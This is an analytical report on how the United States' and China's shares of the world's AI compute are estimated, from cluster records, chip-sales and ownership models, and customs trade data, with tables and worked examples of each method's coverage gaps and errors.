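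Memory often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. When the chip serves only a few users at once, it does little arithmetic with each parameter it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are often idle. Its speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second.

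Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about one-seventh of the H100's computing power but high memory bandwidth, and on some workloads it runs models about as well as an H100. A cluster of 70,000 H20s would count as only 10,000 H100-equivalents, although on those workloads it could do nearly as much as 70,000 H100s. A country that relied on such chips would have a much larger share of the world's capacity to run models than its share of FLOP/s suggests.

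Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing clusters by FLOP/s for training and by memory bandwidth for running models. Epoch AI's records have no field for memory bandwidth. Readers can look it up for clusters whose chips they know, but anonymization hides the chips in the Chinese records, so readers cannot work out from the public file how China's share would change if clusters were compared by memory bandwidth.

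## What the dataset misses and how that could move the shares

The shares describe only the clusters that Pilz and colleagues found. Nobody knows the world total, so they estimated their coverage at 10–20% by comparing their records with four kinds of outside data: the number of AI chips manufactured, the number of chips the largest companies had, China's total AI compute, and the clusters used to train the largest AI models.

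### Coverage by chip type

Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to end up in clusters that fit their definition. If so, the number of chips made is a fair guide to how many they should have found. The table compares estimated chip production through the end of 2024 with the number of chips in the dataset's operating clusters. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for sale in China.

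| Chip | Number made | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| All chips | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

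The dataset best covers chips that many different customers buy. Publicity for a customer's project helps Nvidia and AMD sell more chips. Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and had little reason to announce more than a few large clusters.

The production figures are rough. Press reports put H100 output at 500,000 in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, but one analyst thought Nvidia made as many as 1.5 million in the last quarter of 2024, and the upper figure of 4.5 million is based on that estimate. For TPUs, Pilz and colleagues used a reported figure of 2 million for 2023 and assumed the same for 2024. The percentages for the H100 and H200 also don't match the counts beside them, since 830,000 is 18–33% of the range given.

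The bottom row counts every chip equally, although most TPUs at the time were much slower than an H100. Excluding TPUs, coverage would be about 13–20%, so the dataset probably covers a larger share of the world's compute than of its chips.

### Coverage by company

Pilz and colleagues also collected public claims about how many chips eight large companies had at the end of 2024. CoreWeave is an American company that rents out AI chips. "Hopper" is Nvidia's name for the chip generation that includes the H100 and the much slower H20.

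| Company | Publicly reported chips | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 GPUs | 57,000 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 Hoppers | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 H100s | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 Hoppers | 0 | 0% |
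| All eight | 2.1–2.5 million | 340,000 | 14–16% |

Nobody outside the companies can verify these claims, and some of the sources contradict each other. The Microsoft figure, for example, is based on the assumption that the company accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in both 2023 and 2024 and bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers.

The paper is also inconsistent about two of the companies. CoreWeave's 57,000 chips are 33% of 175,000, but the table has 23%, which is their share of CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs of all kinds. Amazon has 0% in the table but 10% in the paper's summary of its limitations and in Epoch AI's documentation of the dataset. The summary probably counts the clusters with 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023, which would be 10% of its 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues left those clusters out of their analysis because Amazon did not say whether the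 chips were all on one campus, so the table probably omits them.

The dataset has 17–21% of the chips attributed to the six American companies but only 1.5% of those attributed to ByteDance and Tencent. If that gap held for all American and Chinese compute, the published figures would greatly understate China's share. But the comparison leaves out any cluster whose chips the researchers could not identify, and many Chinese records give only a total speed. For instance, the researchers found two Tencent clusters but could not learn what chips they had or how fast they were.

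### Comparing the Chinese records with China's total

China is the only country for which Pilz and colleagues found a usable outside total. It comes from the market research firm IDC, which publishes a yearly study of Chinese AI computing with the server maker Inspur. 谷, a Chinese journalist, reported that the study gave a figure of 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, up 74% in a year, and forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. One EFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

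In a company filing published by HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated China's AI computing at 526 EFLOPS in 2024, more than a quarter below IDC's figure. The table compares both series with the dataset, in EFLOPS at the end of each year, assuming Frost & Sullivan also counted 16-bit speed.

| Year | Dataset | IDC | Coverage (IDC) | Frost & Sullivan | Coverage (Frost & Sullivan) |
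|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | 60.3 | 17% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 110.9 | 17% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 182.5 | 19% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 294.5 | 14% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 526.0 | 28% |

Pilz and colleagues used only the IDC figures and concluded that their dataset covered 10–20% of Chinese compute throughout. They add that true coverage is probably somewhat higher, since IDC's total includes hardware that would not meet their definition.

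The yearly figures also help show whether export controls caused the near-stall in China's recorded compute in 2023, a question the country shares leave open. IDC's total grew by 60% that year, while the dataset's grew by about 20%. In 2024, IDC's total grew 1.7-fold and the dataset's grew 3.5-fold. If IDC is right, the researchers found a smaller part of China's new hardware in 2023 and a much larger part in 2024, and the stall is weak evidence of the controls' effect.

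Coverage may have risen again by March 2025, when the dataset's Chinese total was 190 EFLOPS. If China's compute grew at the rate IDC forecast, the true total was about 770 EFLOPS, so coverage was about 25%, above the top of the published range.

Official Chinese figures are harder to use because they do not always count the same thing. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), from a government research institute, gives 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit for June 2025, within about 10% of IDC's projected path. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) repeats the 788 but compares it with 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, which would mean nearly ninefold growth in six months. The dataset alone had 146 EFLOPS by then, so the 90 cannot be a 16-bit total, though it may be a 32-bit one.

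CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about 50% above IDC's forecast. China may have built faster than IDC expected, or officials may have broadened what they count. Estimates of how much of China's compute a dataset covers can therefore differ a lot depending on which total they use.

### Coverage of the largest training runs

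The last check used Epoch AI's records of AI models. Pilz and colleagues took the 25 largest training runs as of March 2025 and searched their own dataset for the cluster used for each one.

Of the 25 models on their list, the researchers found a confirmed or presumed match for six, including Colossus for xAI's Grok-3 and a Microsoft cluster in Iowa for GPT-4. For three more, they had a cluster that fit the description but no confirmation that the developer had used it. Another three matches were circular, because the researchers knew about those clusters only from reports of the training runs. That makes 12 matches, or nine without the circular ones. Three of the nine are Llama models, which Meta probably trained on the same one or two clusters. The researchers found no cluster for any of Anthropic's three Claude models on the list.

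They did slightly better with the largest Chinese training runs, finding a plausible cluster for about two-thirds of them. This is some evidence that their Chinese records are no worse than their American ones, at least for clusters that trained well-known models. It is much weaker evidence about the many clusters that companies use to run finished models. Those clusters seldom make the news, which is probably also why the search found half of the training clusters but only 10–20% of all compute.

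### Why clusters go unreported

A company that announces only its largest clusters can impress investors without showing competitors how much compute it has. Hyperscalers buy a large fraction of all AI chips, and they gain nothing from publishing the number and size of their smaller clusters. Most hyperscalers are American, so this secrecy probably hides more compute in the United States than anywhere else.

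Governments publish more than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the shares of countries where research machines make up much of the recorded compute. But the searches used to build the dataset could easily miss announcements in languages other than English or Chinese. The shares for Japan and the countries of the European Union could therefore be too high or too low.

Chinese owners also risk American sanctions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often responded to Chinese supercomputer announcements by putting the organizations involved on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Those listed included the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers. The export controls of October 2022 gave owners another reason to stay silent, especially those with smuggled chips. Even owners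 who bought their chips legally might prefer not to draw attention to them.

When Chinese owners do publish data, some give the number of server racks, which the researchers could not easily convert into chips. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, Haag (2025) considers indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable for such reasons and warns that smuggling may lead outsiders to underestimate the total.

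Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this had little effect on the dataset's coverage. They added fewer Chinese clusters for 2021 and 2022, then more again for 2024. Their comparison with IDC is less reassuring, since coverage of China fell to 10% in 2023 before doubling.

### How unequal coverage changes the shares

Low coverage does not distort national shares by itself. If the researchers had found exactly 10% of the compute in every country, each country's share of the dataset would equal its share of the world. The shares go wrong when coverage differs between countries. To correct for this, divide each country's recorded compute by its coverage, then recalculate the shares:

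true share of country *c* = (*R<sub>c</sub>* ÷ *k<sub>c</sub>*) ÷ the sum of (*R<sub>i</sub>* ÷ *k<sub>i</sub>*) over all countries

Here *R* is a country's recorded compute, and *k* is its coverage, the fraction of its real compute that the dataset contains. In March 2025, the recorded totals were 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the United States and 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> for China. The published American share of 75% implies about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> for all other countries together.

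If coverage was 20% in China and 10% everywhere else, the true totals would be 91 × 10<sup>20</sup> for the United States, 9.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> for China and 12 × 10<sup>20</sup> for the others, or 112.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> in all. The American share would be 91 ÷ 112.5, or 81%. The table shows this case and two others, all with coverage in the published range of 10–20%.

| Assumed coverage | United States | China | Others |
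|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| US and others 10%, China 20% | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| US 20%, China 10%, others 15% | 63% | 26% | 11% |

(As before, the rounded totals would give China nearly 16% in the top row.)

China's share more than triples between the middle row and the bottom one, although both rows have the same recorded clusters. Epoch AI warns on its page of country shares that the true figures could easily differ by five or more percentage points, and in these examples they differ by up to 12.

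The size of the American lead over China depends on the ratio between the two countries' coverages. The United States has 4.8 times as much recorded 16-bit compute as China, so the two countries would have equal compute if American coverage were 4.8 times Chinese coverage, for instance 20% against about 4%. In that example, China would have about 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, roughly six times what IDC's figures imply for March 2025. Erasing the American lead would therefore take a very large error in IDC's total or an enormous amount of hidden hardware.

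### Is the dataset representative?

In a note under their charts of country shares, Pilz and colleagues give the 10–20% estimate and acknowledge that coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of hardware. They say they believe the overall distribution "remains broadly representative". The same statement is still on the dataset's home page.

The claim depends on coverage being similar across countries. The paper says that its coverage of China is similar to its coverage of the United States, but also that it found no reliable performance totals for any country except China. Its estimate of American coverage therefore uses chip counts for large companies, while its estimate of Chinese coverage uses IDC's total in FLOP/s. These are different measures, and even if coverage of both countries falls within 10–20%, the table above shows how much the shares could still move.

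Epoch AI gives more specific estimates of coverage, about 15% for major American companies and about 20% for China, but none for other countries. The 15% appears to be the average for all eight companies in the paper, including China's ByteDance and Tencent. Using Epoch AI's figures as they stand and assuming 15% coverage elsewhere, the formula gives the United States 78%, China 12% and other countries 10%. The published American share would then be slightly too low.

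The gaps by chip type suggest large omissions for both the United States and China. About 3.9 million TPUs are missing. If each was only a fifth as fast as an H100, together they would have about 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, equal to 85% of the recorded American total. The million missing H20s, at one-seventh of an H100 each, would have about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, equal to 74% of the recorded Chinese total. These omissions would largely cancel out in the shares if most of the TPUs were in the United States and most of the H20s in China. But some of the H20s may already be counted in the Chinese records that give no chip type, and Google has data centers abroad.

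IDC's total can also be used to check China's share without guessing how much Chinese capacity the dataset covers. If China had about 770 EFLOPS in March 2025, and the dataset covered 10–20% of capacity in the rest of the world, China's true share was 7–13%, a little below the published 15%. A total of 770 EFLOPS would also contradict another of the paper's notes, that each country's real capacity is probably 5–10 times the recorded amount, because even five times China's recorded amount is 950 EFLOPS.

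The shares of countries other than the United States and China are the least certain. If the dataset covers 15% of the compute in those two countries but only 5% of the compute elsewhere, the other countries would have about 25% of the world's compute, not 10%. Pilz and colleagues had no outside total that could rule this out. The order of the two leading countries is much more certain than any of the percentages. Later estimates of the world's chip stock start from sales, which avoids the problem of unannounced clusters, but other evidence is needed to show where the chips went.

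### How the 75% loses its caveat

People who quote the American share often leave out the coverage estimate. The omission starts in the paper, where the abstract gives 75% as the American share of performance in the dataset but the conclusion gives it as the share of global performance. Epoch AI opens its page of country shares by stating that the United States has about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance, and gives the coverage estimate only after a long data table.

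*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cited that page and the paper. Its main text states that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI compute capacity as of May 2025. The report mentions only in the small print under the accompanying chart that the data covered 10–20% of global cluster performance.

Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), a news article about the report, then repeated the 74% without its caveats. The figure came from a dataset of publicly known clusters that covers perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute, but anyone who read only the article would think it covered all of it.

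Some sources have changed what the US share measures or the date it applies to. Haag wrote that the United States controls 74% of high-end AI compute, although the dataset assigns clusters to countries by location, and put the coverage estimate in a chart note. In early 2026, the bank MUFG wrote that the United States "currently controls" about 75% and labeled the data as estimates for 2025–26. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) kept the May 2025 date but described the figure as a share of the world's advanced AI clusters, not of their performance.

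## Estimates from chip sales and company ownership

A company can keep a cluster secret, but the listed companies that sell AI chips have to publish their revenue every quarter. In January 2026, Epoch AI used those figures to estimate the number of AI chips sold worldwide since 2022, including chips in unannounced clusters. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented a second dataset, which breaks the chips down by owner. Neither dataset shows which country a chip is in, but together they give a world total to compare with the cluster records and an estimate of the share that American and Chinese companies own.

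### From revenue to H100-equivalents

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI makes the same calculation for each chip model in each quarter:

H100-equivalents = revenue from that model ÷ price per chip × speed of the chip relative to an H100

Nvidia's revenue is the most reliable input. The company reports its data center sales every quarter and separates computing from networking. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data assumes that 95–99% of computing revenue came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

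Nvidia does not consistently publish its revenue by chip model, but its executives give clues when they present financial results. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said that Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's, made up nearly 70% of data center computing revenue. AMD publishes less detail and reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies mainly on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

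Prices come from press reports and analysts. Their figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include part of the server as well as the chip. Epoch AI therefore uses a price range for each chip model, such as $25,000–32,000 for an H100 sold in 2024. It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, then reports the median and a 90% interval.

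### One quarter worked through

Nvidia's first large sales of the B200, a Blackwell chip, came in the quarter that ended in January 2025, when its Blackwell revenue was about $11 billion. Epoch AI's price range for the B200 is $33,000–42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion would pay for about 297,000 chips.

Roughly two-thirds of that quarter fell in 2024. Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, so about 198,000 of the chips would have been sold in the last three months of 2024. Its listed estimate for that period is 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. A B200 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so the listed estimate equals 508,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 434,000 to 593,000.

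The same dataset gives these figures for all of Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Chip | Chips sold | Typical price | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 127,000 | $25,000 | 127,000 | 104,000–155,000 | 40,000 |
| H20 | 17,000 | $12,000 | 2,600 | 2,200–3,000 | 12,500 |
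| B200 | 347,000 | $37,000 | 877,000 | 752,000–1,021,000 | 68,000 |
| B300 | 541,000 | $43,000 | 1,367,000 | 1,164,000–1,612,000 | 59,000 |
| All | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 | | |

A billion dollars spent on H20s bought less than a fifth of the compute it would have bought in B200s, so a country's share of Nvidia's revenue can be very different from its share of the compute. H20s brought in about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue while the company could sell them freely in China, but they made up about 4% of the compute it sold in 2024.

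Epoch AI checked its Nvidia model against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that through October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model estimates 4.3 million of the older chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. If all the Blackwells were B200s or B300s, the model's total compute is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to the older chips or set its Blackwell prices too high.

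### Google, Amazon and the Chinese chip designers

Google did not sell its TPUs to other companies before 2026, so it had no TPU sales revenue to report. But it buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges production. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom processor revenue, or about $12 billion.

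Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated cost of the chip's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000 for the TPUv7.

The weakest part of the TPU estimate is the split between generations, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, expert feedback led it to assume that Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner than it had previously assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revision raised the estimate of compute in TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

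The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips needed a larger correction. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) started from two data center sites that Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic. They estimated that the sites would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026 and guessed that this was about half of the world's stock, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, well below the bottom of the range. The difference between the 2.5 million estimate and Amazon's figure is about 740,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025.

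For Huawei, Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines the estimates of outside analysts. It settled on 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the faster 910C for 2025, mostly following SemiAnalysis. Together they come to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip, which would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 chips in total. (Its figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.)

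Epoch AI later added Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer whose annual report implies sales of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each with about a quarter of an H100's speed. It still leaves out chips designed by several companies, including Intel, Meta, Microsoft and some startups. It thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's January 2026 total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, those chips alone could draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. Epoch AI's estimate now includes sales for all of 2025 and totals about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025.

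These figures also provide a separate check on how much Pilz and colleagues found. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. The clusters in the older dataset had a little over 1 million in March 2025, or about 15% of that total, which is in the middle of the published range of 10–20%. The comparison is rough because some chips sold in 2024 were not yet running in March and the older dataset often lacks 8-bit speeds.

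Growth has slowed since 2023. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to all sales since 2022 and found that the compute sold per quarter had grown 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the surge after ChatGPT's release, with growth that Epoch AI put at roughly 6 times in 2023. The lower rate of 2.5 times a year covers only the period since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to reported revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026.

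If the total has also grown 2.5 times a year, it would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Much of the growth now comes from faster chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. For the same quarter of 2025, the January dataset lists about 780,000 TPUs, which amounted to only 800,000 H100-equivalents.

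### Assigning chips to owners

The ownership dataset starts from the sales estimates and divides each type of chip among its buyers. The division is simple for some chips. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies. It also assigns the models that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to Chinese companies.

The rest of Nvidia's sales are harder to divide. Many of its direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for someone else, and its filings do not name its largest customers. But Nvidia does tell investors what share of its data center revenue ultimately comes from its biggest buyers. The share is usually about 50%, although the group of buyers varies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers"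 to mean those four plus Meta. In mid-2025 the four cloud providers alone accounted for about 50%. In the quarter ending in January 2026 all five companies accounted for slightly over 50%. Their combined share had therefore fallen, since the earlier figure did not include Meta.

To divide this revenue among the five, Epoch AI began with estimates for 2024 from Bloomberg's analysts and Omdia, then adjusted them for 2025. The approximate shares of Nvidia's data center revenue are:

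| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue because Meta's capital spending grew to $72 billion in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of that spending than in 2024, which Epoch AI considered implausible during a rapid expansion of AI data centers.

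A company that gets a discount also receives more chips for its money. If the hyperscalers account for a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, their revenue share understates their number of chips by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, each dollar they spend buys 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as the average price implies. Epoch AI increases the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6% to account for such discounts.

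Epoch AI uses evidence from data centers to estimate how many chips two smaller owners have. For xAI, it uses the capacity of the company's two Colossus sites. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. The chips it added that year averaged about 1,470 watts each, including their share of the server's power. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI therefore converted the added power into chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It then estimated that CoreWeave would have earned $4.9 billion by renting out that many chips, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

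### How much American and Chinese companies own

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter gave lower figures, about two-thirds and 60%. The share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but it rose in both sets of estimates.

Google owns the most compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that it owns about 25% of all compute sold since 2022, with TPUs making up three-quarters of Google's share. The table shows the main owners at the end of 2025 and their shares of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

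| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Google alone (included above) | 5 million | 25% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | about 16% |

The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, so American companies owned at least 78% of the total. If every other owner outside China were also American, the share would be at most about 94%, but it is probably well below that. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects to build computing capacity in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Many of the chips belong to local cloud companies. The last row also includes smuggled chips.

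Some input errors have little effect on these national totals. If Epoch AI has assigned too many Nvidia chips to Microsoft and too few to Meta, the American share stays the same. Even the large error in the Trainium estimate changed that share by less than one percentage point, because the American total was already so large.

The Chinese figure consists of about 400,000 H100-equivalents in legally bought Nvidia chips and 710,000 in Huawei chips. The same sources imply that Chinese companies owned about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 7% of the world total. Their holdings therefore roughly doubled in 2025, but their share fell because buyers elsewhere were installing Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell in China.

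Pilz and colleagues estimated a higher Chinese share for March 2025, 15% measured by 16-bit performance and about 10% in H100-equivalents. These figures are above 7% partly because the cluster records can include smuggled chips, chips older than 2022 and hardware from Chinese designers that the sales data leave out. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's end-2025 share from just over 5% to between 7% and 14%.

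### What sales figures leave out

The sales method fills the two biggest gaps in the cluster records. Pilz and colleagues found under 4% of Google's TPUs and almost none of ByteDance's and Tencent's Nvidia chips, while the sales figures cover those chips even if their owners never mention them. But the method does not show where the chips go after the sale. When Microsoft buys 10,000 B200s, its ownership total is the same whether it installs them in Virginia or Norway, and locating them requires other evidence, such as customs records. The ownership data also cannot show who rents the chips, which *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates separately for five leading developers.

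Some of the chips are not running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its direct customer, which is often a server manufacturer, and the final owner may need weeks or months to install it. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had an estimated 852,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 781,000 were in operation. Because sales are growing so fast, if installation took three months on average, about a fifth of all the compute ever sold would not yet be running at any given time. These delays would affect national shares only if companies in some countries took longer than others, for instance because they had to wait for electricity.

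Epoch AI also does not subtract failed or retired chips, though it expects an AI chip to last three to six years. Removing every chip sold in 2022 would lower the world total at the end of 2025 by only about 1%, because companies sold so many more chips in later years. Retirements will reduce China's recorded share slightly more than the American share. Chips from 2022 and 2023 make up about 16% of the compute that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese companies, compared with 8% of the world total.

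## Estimates from customs records

Most AI chips cross a border on the way to a data center, so customs records can help show where they end up. Sales figures do not show this. On 27 October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI released the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database that combines customs records with data on domestic chip production. They estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

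Raw customs totals show a very different distribution. Between January 2022 and July 2025, the United States took only about a third of the world's imports of AI-related computer equipment by value, and China and Hong Kong together took about a quarter. Converting import values into shares of compute requires several corrections, and each can introduce errors.

### Why Taiwan is a useful starting point

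After the silicon for an AI chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer still has to join the pieces to stacks of fast memory in a single package. The leading process for this is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), from the Taiwanese company TSMC. Epoch AI tracks it separately as one of three critical components of AI chips. According to 何, the customs estimate relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

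Researchers can use customs records to trace AI chips shipped from Taiwan. This method works for Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and it does not depend on buyers announcing their purchases. The main exception is chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies that are manufactured and packaged in China.

Trade figures for bare chips can be misleading, though, because finished chips are seldom shipped on their own. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts US chip imports at roughly 15% of world production, because the country ends up with about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%. Yet the United States reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs offices list under other headings.

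### Product codes

Importers and exporters label their goods with codes from the Harmonized System, a classification that nearly all countries share down to the sixth digit. It has no code for AI chips. These four come closest:

| Code | Official category | AI goods it may include |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips before anyone mounts them on a board |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers |
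| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Boards and cards with AI chips |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards and other server parts |

All four codes include many ordinary goods. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a page of trade statistics, uses code 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and counts $304 billion of imports in 2023. Nvidia's data center computing revenue a year later was a third of that, so most of the $304 billion must have been for other processors or chips that crossed more than one border. World Trade Atlas, a website that charts similar data, warns that the codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

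The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the February 2026 staff note that also uses Epoch AI's cluster records, adds up the last three codes in the table. The staff warn that their total may be too low, because some AI products fall under other codes, or too high, because the three codes include products unrelated to AI. Their monthly figures give these shares of world imports by value:

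| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| China and Hong Kong | 24% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| European Union | 10% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Mexico | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Others | 31% | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| World imports | $278 billion | $249 billion | $393 billion | $322 billion |

(Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

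In 2022, before the surge in AI chip sales, the world imported about $23 billion of these goods a month, most of it ordinary equipment. A crude correction is to assume that trade in ordinary equipment has stayed at its 2022 level and count only the increase since then. The United States accounts for about 52% of that increase in the first seven months of 2025, compared with 40% of all imports in that period. The share of China and Hong Kong hardly changes, at 26%.

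Price is a better filter where customs records include the number of units or their weight. Eight H100s alone cost $200,000 or more, so a server containing them is easy to tell from an office computer. The filter is less useful for parts, since an expensive shipment of boards could be a few AI boards or thousands of cheap ones.

### The same trade under different codes

Even when two countries agree on the value of a shipment, they may not agree on what it was. The Federal Reserve staff compare American records of imports from Taiwan with Taiwanese records of exports to the United States. For January to July 2025, their figures add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

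| Code | American import records | Taiwanese export records |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The totals are within 4% of each other, but Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much under 8471.80 as the United States did. An estimate of AI hardware based on that code alone would therefore depend heavily on which country's records were used.

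The code under which goods are recorded can also change suddenly. Taiwan's recorded exports of parts to the United States rose from $1.0 billion in June 2025 to $4.8 billion in July, while American records show a slight fall in imports of parts from Taiwan. Shipping times might explain some of the difference, but a change in labeling seems more likely than a boom in parts. Adding the three codes together avoids most of this problem but includes more ordinary equipment.

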